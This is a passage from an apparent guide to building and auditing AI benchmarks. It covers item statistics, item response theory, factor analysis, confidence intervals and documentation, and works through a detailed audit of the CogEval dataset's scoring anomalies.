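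Suppose 60 of 400 items are suspect, and a system gets 92% of those right and 78% of the others. Its overall score is 80.1%, but the designer should report 78% as the main result and 92% beside it. The gap may exist only because the suspect items are easier. If a system that can't have seen the suspect items has the same gap, exposure is probably not the cause.

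## Testing the finished set with statistics

Once the items have passed these checks, the designer can test many systems on the whole set and record the results in a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, marking right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Patterns in this table can reveal problems that careful readers miss. For example, an item may look good even though the strongest systems fail it and the weakest pass it.

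### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest measure of an item's *difficulty* is the share of systems that get it right, so a high number means an easy item. *Discrimination* is how well the item separates strong systems from weak ones. A common measure is the correlation between systems' scores on the item and their scores on the rest of the set.

Suppose systems A to F score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the rest of the rule-chaining set. Here are their results on four invented items:

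| Item | Systems that got it right | Share right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, E, F | 50% | 0.88 |
| 2 | B, C, F | 50% | 0.10 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 50% | −0.68 |
| 4 | All six | 100% | None |

The first three items are equally difficult, but only item 1 separates the strong systems from the weak ones. Item 2 may depend on something other than chaining. Item 3 may have a wrong key, because the systems that do best elsewhere tend to fail it. Item 4 can't distinguish these systems at all, though it might distinguish weaker ones. (Six systems are far too few for a real analysis.)

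If most items are like item 4, the set has a *ceiling effect*, and a real difference between two strong systems won't show up in their scores. If nearly every system fails, the set has a *floor effect*. On yes/no items the floor is about 50%, so a score of 52% may mean that a system can't do the task at all.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark items. The collection includes 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder than MMLU. Many of these items were very easy for the 72 models tested, all released after June 2024. Some had poor discrimination, meaning they did little to separate stronger models from weaker ones, even though experts had reviewed them.

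Poor discrimination is a reason to reread an item before deciding whether to delete it. The measure compares an item with the rest of the set, so if most items share a shortcut, the few sound ones may look flawed. It also can't detect a flaw that affects every item equally. For example, in the first version of the tile generator, every longer chain gave away its answer in the same way, but the items could still have had excellent statistics.

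The results also depend on which models are used. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had six models answer each item 20 times and flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would easily explain. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K with six Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% with six models from several families. Their threshold allows up to about 5% of sound items to be flagged by chance, so the 3.8% is no evidence of a problem. The 28.1% may partly reflect differences between the families, such as how they format answers.

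### Correlations with other tests

If the set measures deduction, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other deduction tests (*convergent validity*) and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The other tests should vary in format as well, because two tests can agree just by sharing one. Here are two invented sets of correlations with the yes/no tile items:

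| Other test | Good pattern | Worrying pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction, open answers | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reading, yes/no answers | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reading, open answers | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If sharing a format matters more than sharing an ability, the tile scores may mostly reflect how systems handle yes/no questions.

Published benchmarks often look more like the second column. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They excluded eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the others ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. In a subset of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted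 similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

The result shows that a benchmark's label is weak evidence that its score measures the named ability in particular. It doesn't show that narrower abilities are inseparable, because the concepts were broad. "Reasoning", for example, covered tests that may have little in common.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is one of the clearest cases. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the system is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A system might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly about what follows from the text. On average, the correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

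Desai and colleagues published their models' answers, which makes such a check practical for others. The designer of a new set can test some of the same models on it and compare their scores with the published ones.

### Item response theory

Average scores treat all items alike. *Item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of each system and the properties of each item together. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

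$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and $a$ is its discrimination. A higher $b$ means a harder item, whereas a higher share of correct answers means an easier one. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For an item with $b$ = 1 and $a$ = 2, systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If $a$ is only 0.5, they succeed 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

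For yes/no items, the formula needs a floor for guessing. With a floor of 50%, the first item's figures become 56%, 75% and 94%.

Because ability and difficulty share a scale, the method can show whether a set has hard enough items. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a version with two further parameters to analyse 11 well-known benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3. In the two-parameter formula with $a$ = 1, a system two units above an item's difficulty gets it right 88% of the time. The study's exact values are uncertain because it used only 12 models.

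The method can also reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes using 1% to 3% of the questions to predict how models would do on eight safety benchmarks.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the usual version assumes answers depend mainly on one ability. It also assumes that, for a system of a given ability, success on one item doesn't make success on another more likely. Tile items written from the same list of rules probably break the second assumption, because a system that misreads the list may get several of them wrong.

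*Multidimensional* item response theory drops the first assumption and lets one item draw on several abilities. With two abilities, a common form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe how strongly the item depends on each ability and $d$ makes it harder overall. Suppose ability 1 is deduction, ability 2 is reading, and an item has $a_1$ = 2, $a_2$ = 1 and $d$ = 1. A system with average deduction (0) and good reading (1) succeeds half the time. So does one with poor deduction (−1) and superb reading (3). This form therefore treats the demands as compensatory, which is wrong for an item that no amount of skill at reading can solve without deduction.

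### BenchMIRT and the abilities behind safety scores

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the multidimensional method to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The researchers left these labels out of the analysis, but it still produced two main dimensions that matched them fairly well, and every repeat of the analysis produced the same two.

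They then correlated models' scores on each benchmark with their estimated abilities. Here are five of the 16:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
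| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a dimension found this way is usually arbitrary, so the size of the safety correlations matters more than the minus signs. HarmBench mostly tracks safety, while BBQ tracks reasoning and has almost no relation to safety. One BBQ question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, requires keeping track of who is who as well as avoiding assumptions about age. On WMDP, models that reason better score lower, because success means failing to supply dangerous knowledge.

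Some benchmarks mixed safety and reasoning, but in separate groups of questions. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less related to safety than its other questions. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts were more related to reasoning, and the 2,000 harmful ones to safety. A designer who finds such a split can report a separate score for each group.

The BBQ result agrees with the result from Desai and colleagues, who used different models and a different method. BBQ's questions helped to define the dimensions in BenchMIRT, so its 0.85 isn't an independent check, but the agreement makes the finding more convincing. Neither study shows which individual questions models get wrong because of poor reasoning. Control items could test that, for instance by replacing Maria and John with two people who aren't the subject of a stereotype.

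Ai2 also used the estimates to shorten the benchmarks, choosing questions that discriminated well between models and covered a range of difficulty. Keeping only 10% of the questions usually had very little effect on how the models compared in safety or reasoning, and keeping 50% often came even closer to the full set's results. Ai2 chose these questions from the same benchmarks it had used to fit the method, and every model dates from March 2025 or earlier, so the shorter sets may work less well for newer models.

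Shortening a single-capability set can also hide where each model starts to fail. The questions that best separate models overall may all be of one kind, such as four-rule chains, and keeping only those would preserve the ranking but remove the other chain lengths. It is safer to keep a fixed number of questions at each length.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the time whether a model would get an unseen question right, compared with 70% for assuming that a model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions.

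### A deduction test that grouped by animal

The OpenEval data include Task 15 of bAbI, an older collection of simple reasoning tests. The task is meant to measure basic deduction and is similar to the rule-chaining set. One item lists facts, including that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. A system has to combine those two facts to answer "mouse".

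If all the items measured only deduction, the animal in the answer shouldn't matter. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used a form of factor analysis to find which items tended to be right or wrong in the same models, then sorted the items into three clusters:

| Cluster | Answer is "mouse" | Answer is "cat" | Answer is "wolf" | Answer is "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
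| 0 | 225 | 221 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 326 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

(The counts add up to 1,021, although the text mentions 1,000 items.)

The clusters match the answers almost perfectly, so the models differ partly in which animals they tend to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because people and animals in stories are often afraid of wolves, will do well on items in cluster 1 whether or not it follows the facts. The models may still have used deduction, since this tendency may affect their answers only when they are unsure.

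No one could have found this pattern by reading the items, because each one is clear. The designer can look for similar patterns by grouping items by their correct answer and comparing the scores. In the tile set, "yes" and "no" items might form separate clusters because some systems give one answer more often. Scoring matched pairs would remove most of the advantage from that bias. In a set like bAbI, the designer could keep each list of facts and rotate the animals, so that every animal is the right answer equally often.

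### Testing the demand table

The clusters came from an *exploratory* analysis, which looks for whatever groups the data contain. A *confirmatory* analysis tests how well an existing hypothesis fits the data. The demand table can supply the hypothesis, because each 0 is a claim that an item doesn't depend on an ability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, explains the underlying model. With two abilities, it is

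$$x_i = L_{i1}f_1 + L_{i2}f_2 + e_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a system's score on test $i$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are its abilities, and $L_{i1}$ and $L_{i2}$ describe how much the score depends on each. The last term, $e_i$, covers chance and anything peculiar to the test, such as an odd answer format.

Suppose $f_1$ is chaining and $f_2$ is reading. According to the demand table, reading questions don't require chaining, so the designer fixes $L_{i1}$ at zero for them and estimates it for the tile items. If the model fits much worse than one without that restriction, the table may be missing a demand. The designer should also fit a model with only one ability. If that model fits just as well, the data give no reason to report chaining and reading separately.

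Such a test can fail. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac couldn't get an acceptable fit with the CHC categories and settled on two factors, one of which influenced every test.

*Cognitive diagnosis* uses the table in a similar way, but with individual items. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang and colleagues combined their table of 35 mathematical abilities with the answers of 41 models. For each item, their program could use only the abilities marked 1 in the table. It then predicted whether models would answer unseen items correctly. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong answer 80% to 89% of the time within a benchmark and 77% to 86% across benchmarks.

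They also checked whether different benchmarks gave similar estimates of a model's ability in, say, algebra. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in each of three benchmarks, and for 14 of these, the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items were unstable, so a designer who wants to measure an ability needs well over ten items that require it.

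These results alone don't show that the table is right. A model that is good at all mathematics will have high estimates for every ability on every benchmark, and a prediction that it will succeed again will usually be correct. Another check is partly circular, because it compares each estimated ability with accuracy on the items linked to that ability, and the program had used those same items to make the estimate.

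A stricter test is to shuffle the table. The designer moves the 1s in each row to random columns, keeping their number the same, then refits the method and predicts the same unseen items. If the real table predicts no better than 100 shuffled ones, the labels add nothing. If it predicts clearly better, the table captures something about how the items differ.

### When models improve at everything together

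The main objection to all these methods is that larger models with more training usually read, reason and calculate better, so nearly all tests correlate. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. In the same way, a factor that looks like "deduction" may mostly reflect model size.

Kearns examined this with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation, and models' scores on it rose with their size. After he removed the variation in scores that size alone could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the overlap. Training data and methods, which also improve many abilities together, may explain some of the rest.

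Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It produced three sizeable factors instead of one dominant factor. A version without size produced almost the same three as long as it kept the S-shaped curve, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. The new model also predicted unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.64).

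A designer can remove the influence of general ability with a partial correlation. Suppose tile scores and reading scores correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with an average over many unrelated tests. The correlation that remains is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.85 \times 0.85}{1 - 0.85^2} = 0.28.$$

Most of the link between the tile items and reading would then come from general ability. If the correlation with another deduction test stayed at 0.60 after the same correction, that would be much stronger evidence that the set measures deduction. The average shouldn't include deduction tests, because the correction would then remove some of the deduction ability the set is meant to measure.

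The choice of models can also create or hide factors. Twenty versions of one base model may make the same mistakes, so they provide much less information than 20 independent systems. To limit this, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. If every model in the sample reads perfectly, no reading factor will appear, even though every item requires reading. Adding weaker models might reveal it.

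School tests may have thousands of test-takers and 50 items, while AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that some widely used methods gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that they found 30 models too few to recover item properties well. They recommend a check that any designer can run, which is to generate artificial answers from the fitted statistical model, fit it again to those answers, and see whether it recovers the values that produced them.

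ADeLe estimates a system's abilities from that system's answers to items with rated demand levels, so the estimates don't depend on other models. This method and simple comparisons between test items and control items are more realistic than factor analysis for a designer who can test only a few systems.

### How precise the score is

The number of systems matters for studying the items, while the number of items matters for measuring a system. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a sample from all the similar items that someone could have written. If a system gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error and the 95% interval are

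$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

With 400 items and a score of 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 65.5% to 74.5%.

Items from the same template aren't independent. A system that misunderstands the wording of one may misunderstand them all. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard correction, the *design effect*, for groups of equal size:

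$$DEFF = 1 + \rho(B - 1).$$

$B$ is the number of items per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. If the 400 items come from 40 templates of ten and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. The interval widens by the square root of 3.7, to about ±8.6 points, which is what 108 independent items would give.

Generating more items from the same templates barely helps:

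| Items | Templates | Items per template | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 10 | ±8.6 points |
| 800 | 40 | 20 | ±8.2 points |
| 400 | 100 | 4 | ±6.2 points |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | ±4.5 points |

Miller found that allowing for groups nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and tripled it on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. If a designer estimates the standard error from the data instead of assuming a value for $\rho$, the estimate can be too low when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, so 40 templates are slightly too few.

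Repeated answers need similar care. If a system answers each of 400 items five times, the designer has 400 averages, not 2,000 independent results.

To compare two systems, the designer should look at the items on which they differ. Suppose system A gets 280 of 400 independent items right and system B gets 260. If the designer treats the scores as unrelated, A's lead is 5 ± 6.5 points, a range that includes zero. Now suppose both systems were right on 230 items, only A on 50 and only B on 30. Comparing the systems item by item narrows the range to 5 ± 4.4 points, which excludes zero, so A's lead is probably more than luck. If items were generated from templates, the designer should first average the differences within each template.

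### What the documentation must report

Someone who uses the dataset later needs enough information to repeat these checks and to see which claims the scores support. For the rule-chaining set, the documentation might include:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and intended claims | Chaining two to five stated rules in English, without tools; no claims about legal or everyday reasoning |
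| Demands | The full demand table, who filled it in and how often they agreed |
| Origin of every item | Reused, reformed or new, with its source or its template |
| Removed items | How many items each filter removed, and why |
| Answer keys | How the program computed them, and how many people checked |
| Evidence about the target | Scores on pairs, on control items and with part of the item withheld |
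| Exposure | Which items are private, when the others became public and who has received them |
| Test conditions | Model version, date, full prompt, tools, retries and answers per item |
| Scores | 70% ± 8.6 points on 400 items from 40 templates, with a score for each chain length |
| Item statistics | Difficulty and discrimination, with a list of the models used to estimate them |

The designer should also release each system's answer to each item, because average scores can't reveal a wrong answer key or a system's preference for a particular subject, such as wolves. The evaluation already produces them, so the extra work is mostly converting and checking the files. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a shared repository for these answers.

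Publishing models' answers can expose private items, especially if a model repeats the question in its working. The designer can instead publish a code number for each item, along with its template, its demand levels and a 1 or 0 for whether each system answered correctly. These are enough to calculate almost every statistic in this section. Reviewers need the items themselves to check the wording or the answer keys, so the designer could let a few outside reviewers read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish the full set once it is no longer in use.

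## An audit of CogEval, a dataset built by all three routes

CogEval is the dataset behind CogProbe, a benchmark that Cui and colleagues published in March 2026 to test separate mental operations in language models. It has 10,110 English items, each translated into Chinese and Spanish. (An unrelated evaluation from 2023 has the same name.) For every operation, the designers list the number of items, the scoring method and the route that supplied the items. Few benchmark builders give these details, which make an audit possible.

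Cui and colleagues derived five broad capabilities from ACT-R, a theory that explains human thinking as the joint work of separate modules, such as one for retrieving facts and another for applying rules. They then used other psychological theories to divide these capabilities into 16 operations. The table gives the number of items per language.

| Capability | Reused | Reformed | Recreated |
|---|---|---|---|
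| Setting goals | – | Task identification (300), goal decomposition (285) | – |
| Retrieving knowledge | Factual recall (1,000), episodic memory (200) | – | – |
| Applying rules | Deduction (211), causal reasoning (300), mathematics (399) | Classification (300), rule execution (180) | – |
| Association and analogy | Analogy (380) | – | Association (2,000), induction (500) |
| Metacognition | – | – | Self-checking, rationality evaluation, error correction and working memory update (4,055, shared) |
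| **Total** | **2,490** | **1,065** | **6,555** |

Only 500 of the recreated items, those for induction, are new questions with a right answer. Of the rest, 4,055 repeat the items for 11 other operations with a request to reflect, and 2,000 are single cue words. CogEval therefore depends heavily on older data, even though recreated items seem to make up 65% of the dataset. The tested models may have been trained on some of this older data, and the published paper reports no contamination tests.

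### One construction from each route

The items for episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events, come from an existing test. In *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) had a language model write books in which each chapter describes one event with a preselected date, place, person and action. A question might give a date and ask who did something that day. Other questions ask about events that never happened, to check whether a system invents an answer. The test is a good choice for reuse because the books are fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help.

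However, CogEval's 200 items are probably much easier than the originals. Llama3-8B scored 83.0% in English, even though it can process only about 8,000 tokens at once and the shorter of the two main books has about 10,400. GPT-4.1 scored 97.0%. When Huet and colleagues tested the older GPT-4o on the long book, its F1 score was 0.81 for questions about one event and 0.53 for questions about six or more. F1 gives credit for part of a list, whereas CogEval counts only correct answers, so CogEval's scores should have been lower if the items were equally hard. Perhaps its items use single chapters, which would remove the need to pick one event out of many.

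The mix of questions also affects the overall score. On the long book, o1-mini scored 0.97 on questions about events that never happened and 0.05 on questions about a single event, so it seems to have answered "nothing matches" most of the time. Questions with no matching event make up 180 of the short book's 456. If CogEval kept that proportion, a system that always answered "nothing matches" would score 39%, so questions with and without a matching event need separate scores.

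Goal decomposition is a task reformed from PlanBench, which *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes as a set of planning problems that are easy for conventional planning programs but hard for language models. Cui and colleagues automatically extracted the intermediate goals from PlanBench's path-planning problems, and the new task is to name those goals. In an invented example, a van has to collect a parcel from a locked depot and take it to a school. The answer key might list "get the key", "open the depot", "load the parcel" and "deliver the parcel". A system no longer has to work out every move, but it may now have to choose the same goals as the key, at the same level of detail.

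For induction, the designers recreated a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they felt sure. The hidden rule was that the numbers increase, but people tend to think of a narrower rule, like "even numbers that go up by two", and test triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at the first attempt, though 21 found it eventually.

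The hidden rule in CogEval is a lambda, a short Python function such as `lambda x, y, z: x < y < z`. The system sees one triple that fits, can test up to 20 more, and then submits a function of its own. The results include the success rate and the average number of queries. Banatt and colleagues had already built a similar test with 50 hidden functions, up to 30 queries and no starting triple. Cui and colleagues don't cite it, although its results would have been a useful comparison.

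The association items have no right answers. A model gives ten related words for each of 2,000 cues, three times, at a low and a high randomness setting. A program links words with similar meanings into a network and measures, among other things, how few steps separate two words (efficiency) and how often a word's neighbours are linked to each other (clustering).

Cui and colleagues say that GPT-4.1's Chinese network resembles those of highly creative people, and attribute this to the rich meanings of Chinese characters. That resemblance depends on the high randomness setting, where efficiency is 0.387 and clustering is 0.516. At the low setting, these values are 0.273 and 0.426, closer to the Spanish network (0.221 and 0.490) than to the English one (0.400 and 0.107). The method for measuring similarity may also work differently in each language. Rebuilding the networks with several similarity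 measures and random words as a baseline would help show whether the language itself makes the difference.

### What the experts checked

Four experts with doctoral-level training in cognitive science independently judged whether each item required the intended operation and no other. They made more than 24,000 judgements, not counting repeated items, which is far more than most benchmark builders collect. Agreement was well above chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between pairs of experts and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for all four. The designers kept an item if at least three experts agreed on it.

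All 285 goal-decomposition items passed this review, but no model got any of them right. The fourth expert's objections would be worth publishing, because that expert may have noticed a demand the others missed.

A Qwen model translated the items, and bilingual experts rated a sample of 2,800 for accuracy and fluency. The averages were 4.83 and 4.79 out of 5, with good agreement between raters (0.81). A sample with some bad translations can still have a high average. If 4% of the sample had the lowest possible rating and the rest were perfect, the average would be 4.84. The ratings also don't show whether a translated item is as hard as the original or whether the scoring program accepts every correct way to write the answer. Two of the four tested models are also from the Qwen family, so the translator's phrasing may be easier for them to process.

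### Zero accuracy on goal decomposition

Cui and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, each with its reasoning mode on and off. That makes six sets of results in each of three languages, or 18 scores per operation. For goal decomposition, all 18 accuracy scores are zero. If every model answered every item, they gave 5,130 replies and none was correct.

The F1 scores are barely higher. They are zero for Llama, 0.050 to 0.055 for the Qwen models and 0.083 to 0.106 for GPT-4.1. If the key and the reply each list five goals and one matches, F1 is 0.2, so a score of 0.05 is like finding one match in every four replies. This is a floor effect, and it has several possible causes:

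| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The models can't break down goals | People judge a sample of replies without seeing the key | They reject nearly all of them |
| The scoring requires the key's wording | A planning program tries to reach the final goal through the listed steps | It often succeeds on replies that scored zero |
| The keys are wrong or incomplete | Two people answer 50 items | They score close to zero as well |
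| The program can't read the replies | Models receive the key and only have to copy it in the required format | They still score zero |

Translation can't be the main cause, because the English originals have the same problem. The problem seems more likely to lie in the scoring or the answer keys than in the models. The Qwen scores hardly change with the model, the language or the reasoning mode, although turning on reasoning raised one model's English rule execution score from 16% to 40%. Until someone runs these checks, the zeros aren't evidence that the models can't break down goals.

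### GPT-4.1's trouble with English classification

GPT-4.1 got 24.7% of the classification items right in English, 85.6% in Chinese and 86.6% in Spanish. All three versions contain the same 300 items, and a model that can sort them in Chinese and Spanish can almost certainly do so in English. Translation probably didn't make the items easier, because the Qwen models all did better in English.

Llama3-8B also scored lower in English (9.7%) than in Chinese (17.5%) or Spanish (17.0%). The English instructions may ask for a reply format that Qwen models follow and the other two don't, or the scoring program may reject some correct English labels. A typing error is also possible, since 0.847 would fit the other scores well.

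Reading 20 or 30 of GPT-4.1's rejected replies would probably settle the matter. If they name the right category in other words, the scoring is too strict. If they name the wrong one, the designers could rerun the English items with the Chinese instructions. Testing the same items in three languages was wise, because readers of an English-only benchmark might have concluded that GPT-4.1 is bad at classification.

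### Rules that models guess without a query

In three of their six induction runs with reasoning on, the Qwen models averaged less than one query. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift from induction to "superficial pattern matching". But a model that can infer the rule from the starting triple doesn't need to make any queries. In their own example, the triple is 47, 12, 59, and the rule is that the first two numbers add up to the third.

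A good starting triple misleads the solver into guessing a rule that is too narrow. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) explain that if the first guess is narrower than the hidden rule, every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. Only a triple that breaks the guess can expose the mistake, as 1, 2, 3 would in Wason's task. Their version starts with three examples from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, when the hidden rule is a broader one, such as animals. They use words instead of numbers partly because models have very likely seen Wason's task in training. Among the 12 models they tested, those that more often tried examples outside their current guess tended to solve more games.

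Jhaveri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, one of the models in CogEval, with starting triples that fitted four different rules. The model had to test a new triple after each guess. With reasoning on, it solved 41% of the games and took an average of 10.83 turns when it succeeded. With reasoning off, it solved 33% and took an average of 4.93 turns. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that reasoning let the model solve harder rules, which take longer. The low query counts in CogEval may therefore come from easy starting triples rather than from the reasoning mode.

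The scores also raise a question about how many rules the models faced. With 500 right-or-wrong items, every score must be a multiple of 0.002, so 0.463 is impossible. The smallest number of items that fits all the English scores is 41. The query averages fit too, if they cover only the rules that a model solved:

| English run | Score | Rules solved, out of 41 | Average queries | Total queries |
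|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.390 | 16 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.268 | 11 | 7.18 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Plus, reasoning on | 0.463 | 19 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Plus, reasoning off | 0.268 | 11 | 5.36 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.024 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

On this reading, Qwen3-Plus solved at least 13 of its 19 rules without any queries. The average of 15.67 queries that Cui and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B in Chinese would come from three solved rules. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-Plus's English score by 20 points, but with 41 rules the 95% interval for that gain is about ±20 points if we treat the two runs as independent. Its score was 12 points lower in Chinese than in English. That is a difference of five rules, which could easily be chance, though a translated instruction might also be the cause.

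GPT-4.1's single success is also suspicious because the older GPT-4o solved 9 of the 50 rules in the test by Banatt and colleagues, with no starting triple to help it. The rules differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4.1 may have written its functions in a form that CogEval's scoring program rejected. To check, the designers could run each submitted function and the hidden one on thousands of triples and compare the outputs. They could then repeat the test with starting triples that fit several rules. If the reasoning models still guessed immediately and were usually wrong, the criticism of their induction would be much more convincing.

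### Factual recall that improves on reflection

Cui and colleagues write that all models score above 0.65 on factual recall and episodic memory, but four of the 18 factual recall scores are lower. The lowest is 0.410, for Qwen3-32B in English with reasoning off.

After the model reflected on its answers, that score rose by 0.398, to 0.808. It must have corrected at least two-thirds of its wrong answers (0.398 out of 0.590). As far as the paper describes, reflection gave it no new facts, so it evidently already had most of the facts it needed. It may have needed to reason before answering, since it scored 0.775 with reasoning on, or its first replies may have been in the wrong format. The reflection prompt might also have hinted that the answer was wrong. Translation can't explain a low score on the English originals.

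To tell these explanations apart, the designers could first rescore the original replies by hand. They could then ask the questions again without a request to reflect. If the score rose just as much, the gain would not be due to the reflection prompt.

The model's Chinese result doesn't help here, because all four Qwen scores for factual recall in Chinese are identical to those for causal reasoning: 0.830, 0.763, 0.843 and 0.797. One row is probably a copy of the other. The scores more likely belong to the 300 causal-reasoning items than to the 1,000 recall items, because all four end in 0, 3 or 7, as every score on 300 items does when rounded to three decimals.

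CogEval measures error correction by the change in accuracy after reflection, but that change combines the wrong answers a model corrects with the right answers it spoils. If a model corrects 50 wrong answers and spoils 50 right ones, its score stays the same. The designers should report both numbers. They should also check the mathematics results, because reflection left all 18 scores unchanged. Perhaps no revision changed whether an answer was correct, or perhaps nobody rescored the revised answers.

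Asking a model how confident it is also adds a demand. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 psychological tasks. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, but the probabilities the models assigned to their answers did so about as well as people's stated confidence. A model with a poor confidence score in CogEval may therefore have useful information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

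### Are the 16 operations separate?

Cui and colleagues describe their operations as "orthogonal", meaning each varies independently of the others. The published paper reports no control items and no correlations between scores on different operations, so the claim depends on ACT-R and the experts' judgement. Four models would also be too few to test the claim.

They also conclude that the same kinds of task are hard for models and people, with recall the easiest and complex reasoning harder. Their table only partly fits this, because in English GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models scored higher on mathematics (95% to 97%) than on factual recall (41% to 88%). CogEval also has no human scores for comparison. Hou and colleagues did compare models with people, and found large differences even on a simple memory task. With the digits still in view, their models repeated nine digits in order more accurately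 than people (75% against 33%), but they did much worse at reversing three digits (61% against 96%).

The same study offers a way to test CogEval's five capabilities. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. They left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task, first from general performance on the other tasks and then with results from tasks in the same group added. They compared their grouping with all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes and found no reliable advantage over random groupings.

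CogEval's categories are different and might do better. Its designers could find out by repairing the tasks with doubtful scores and then running all the tasks on 50 or more models from many families. If the five capability scores predicted new results no better than scores for random groups of tasks, the 16 task scores could still be useful, but there would be little reason to combine them into five.
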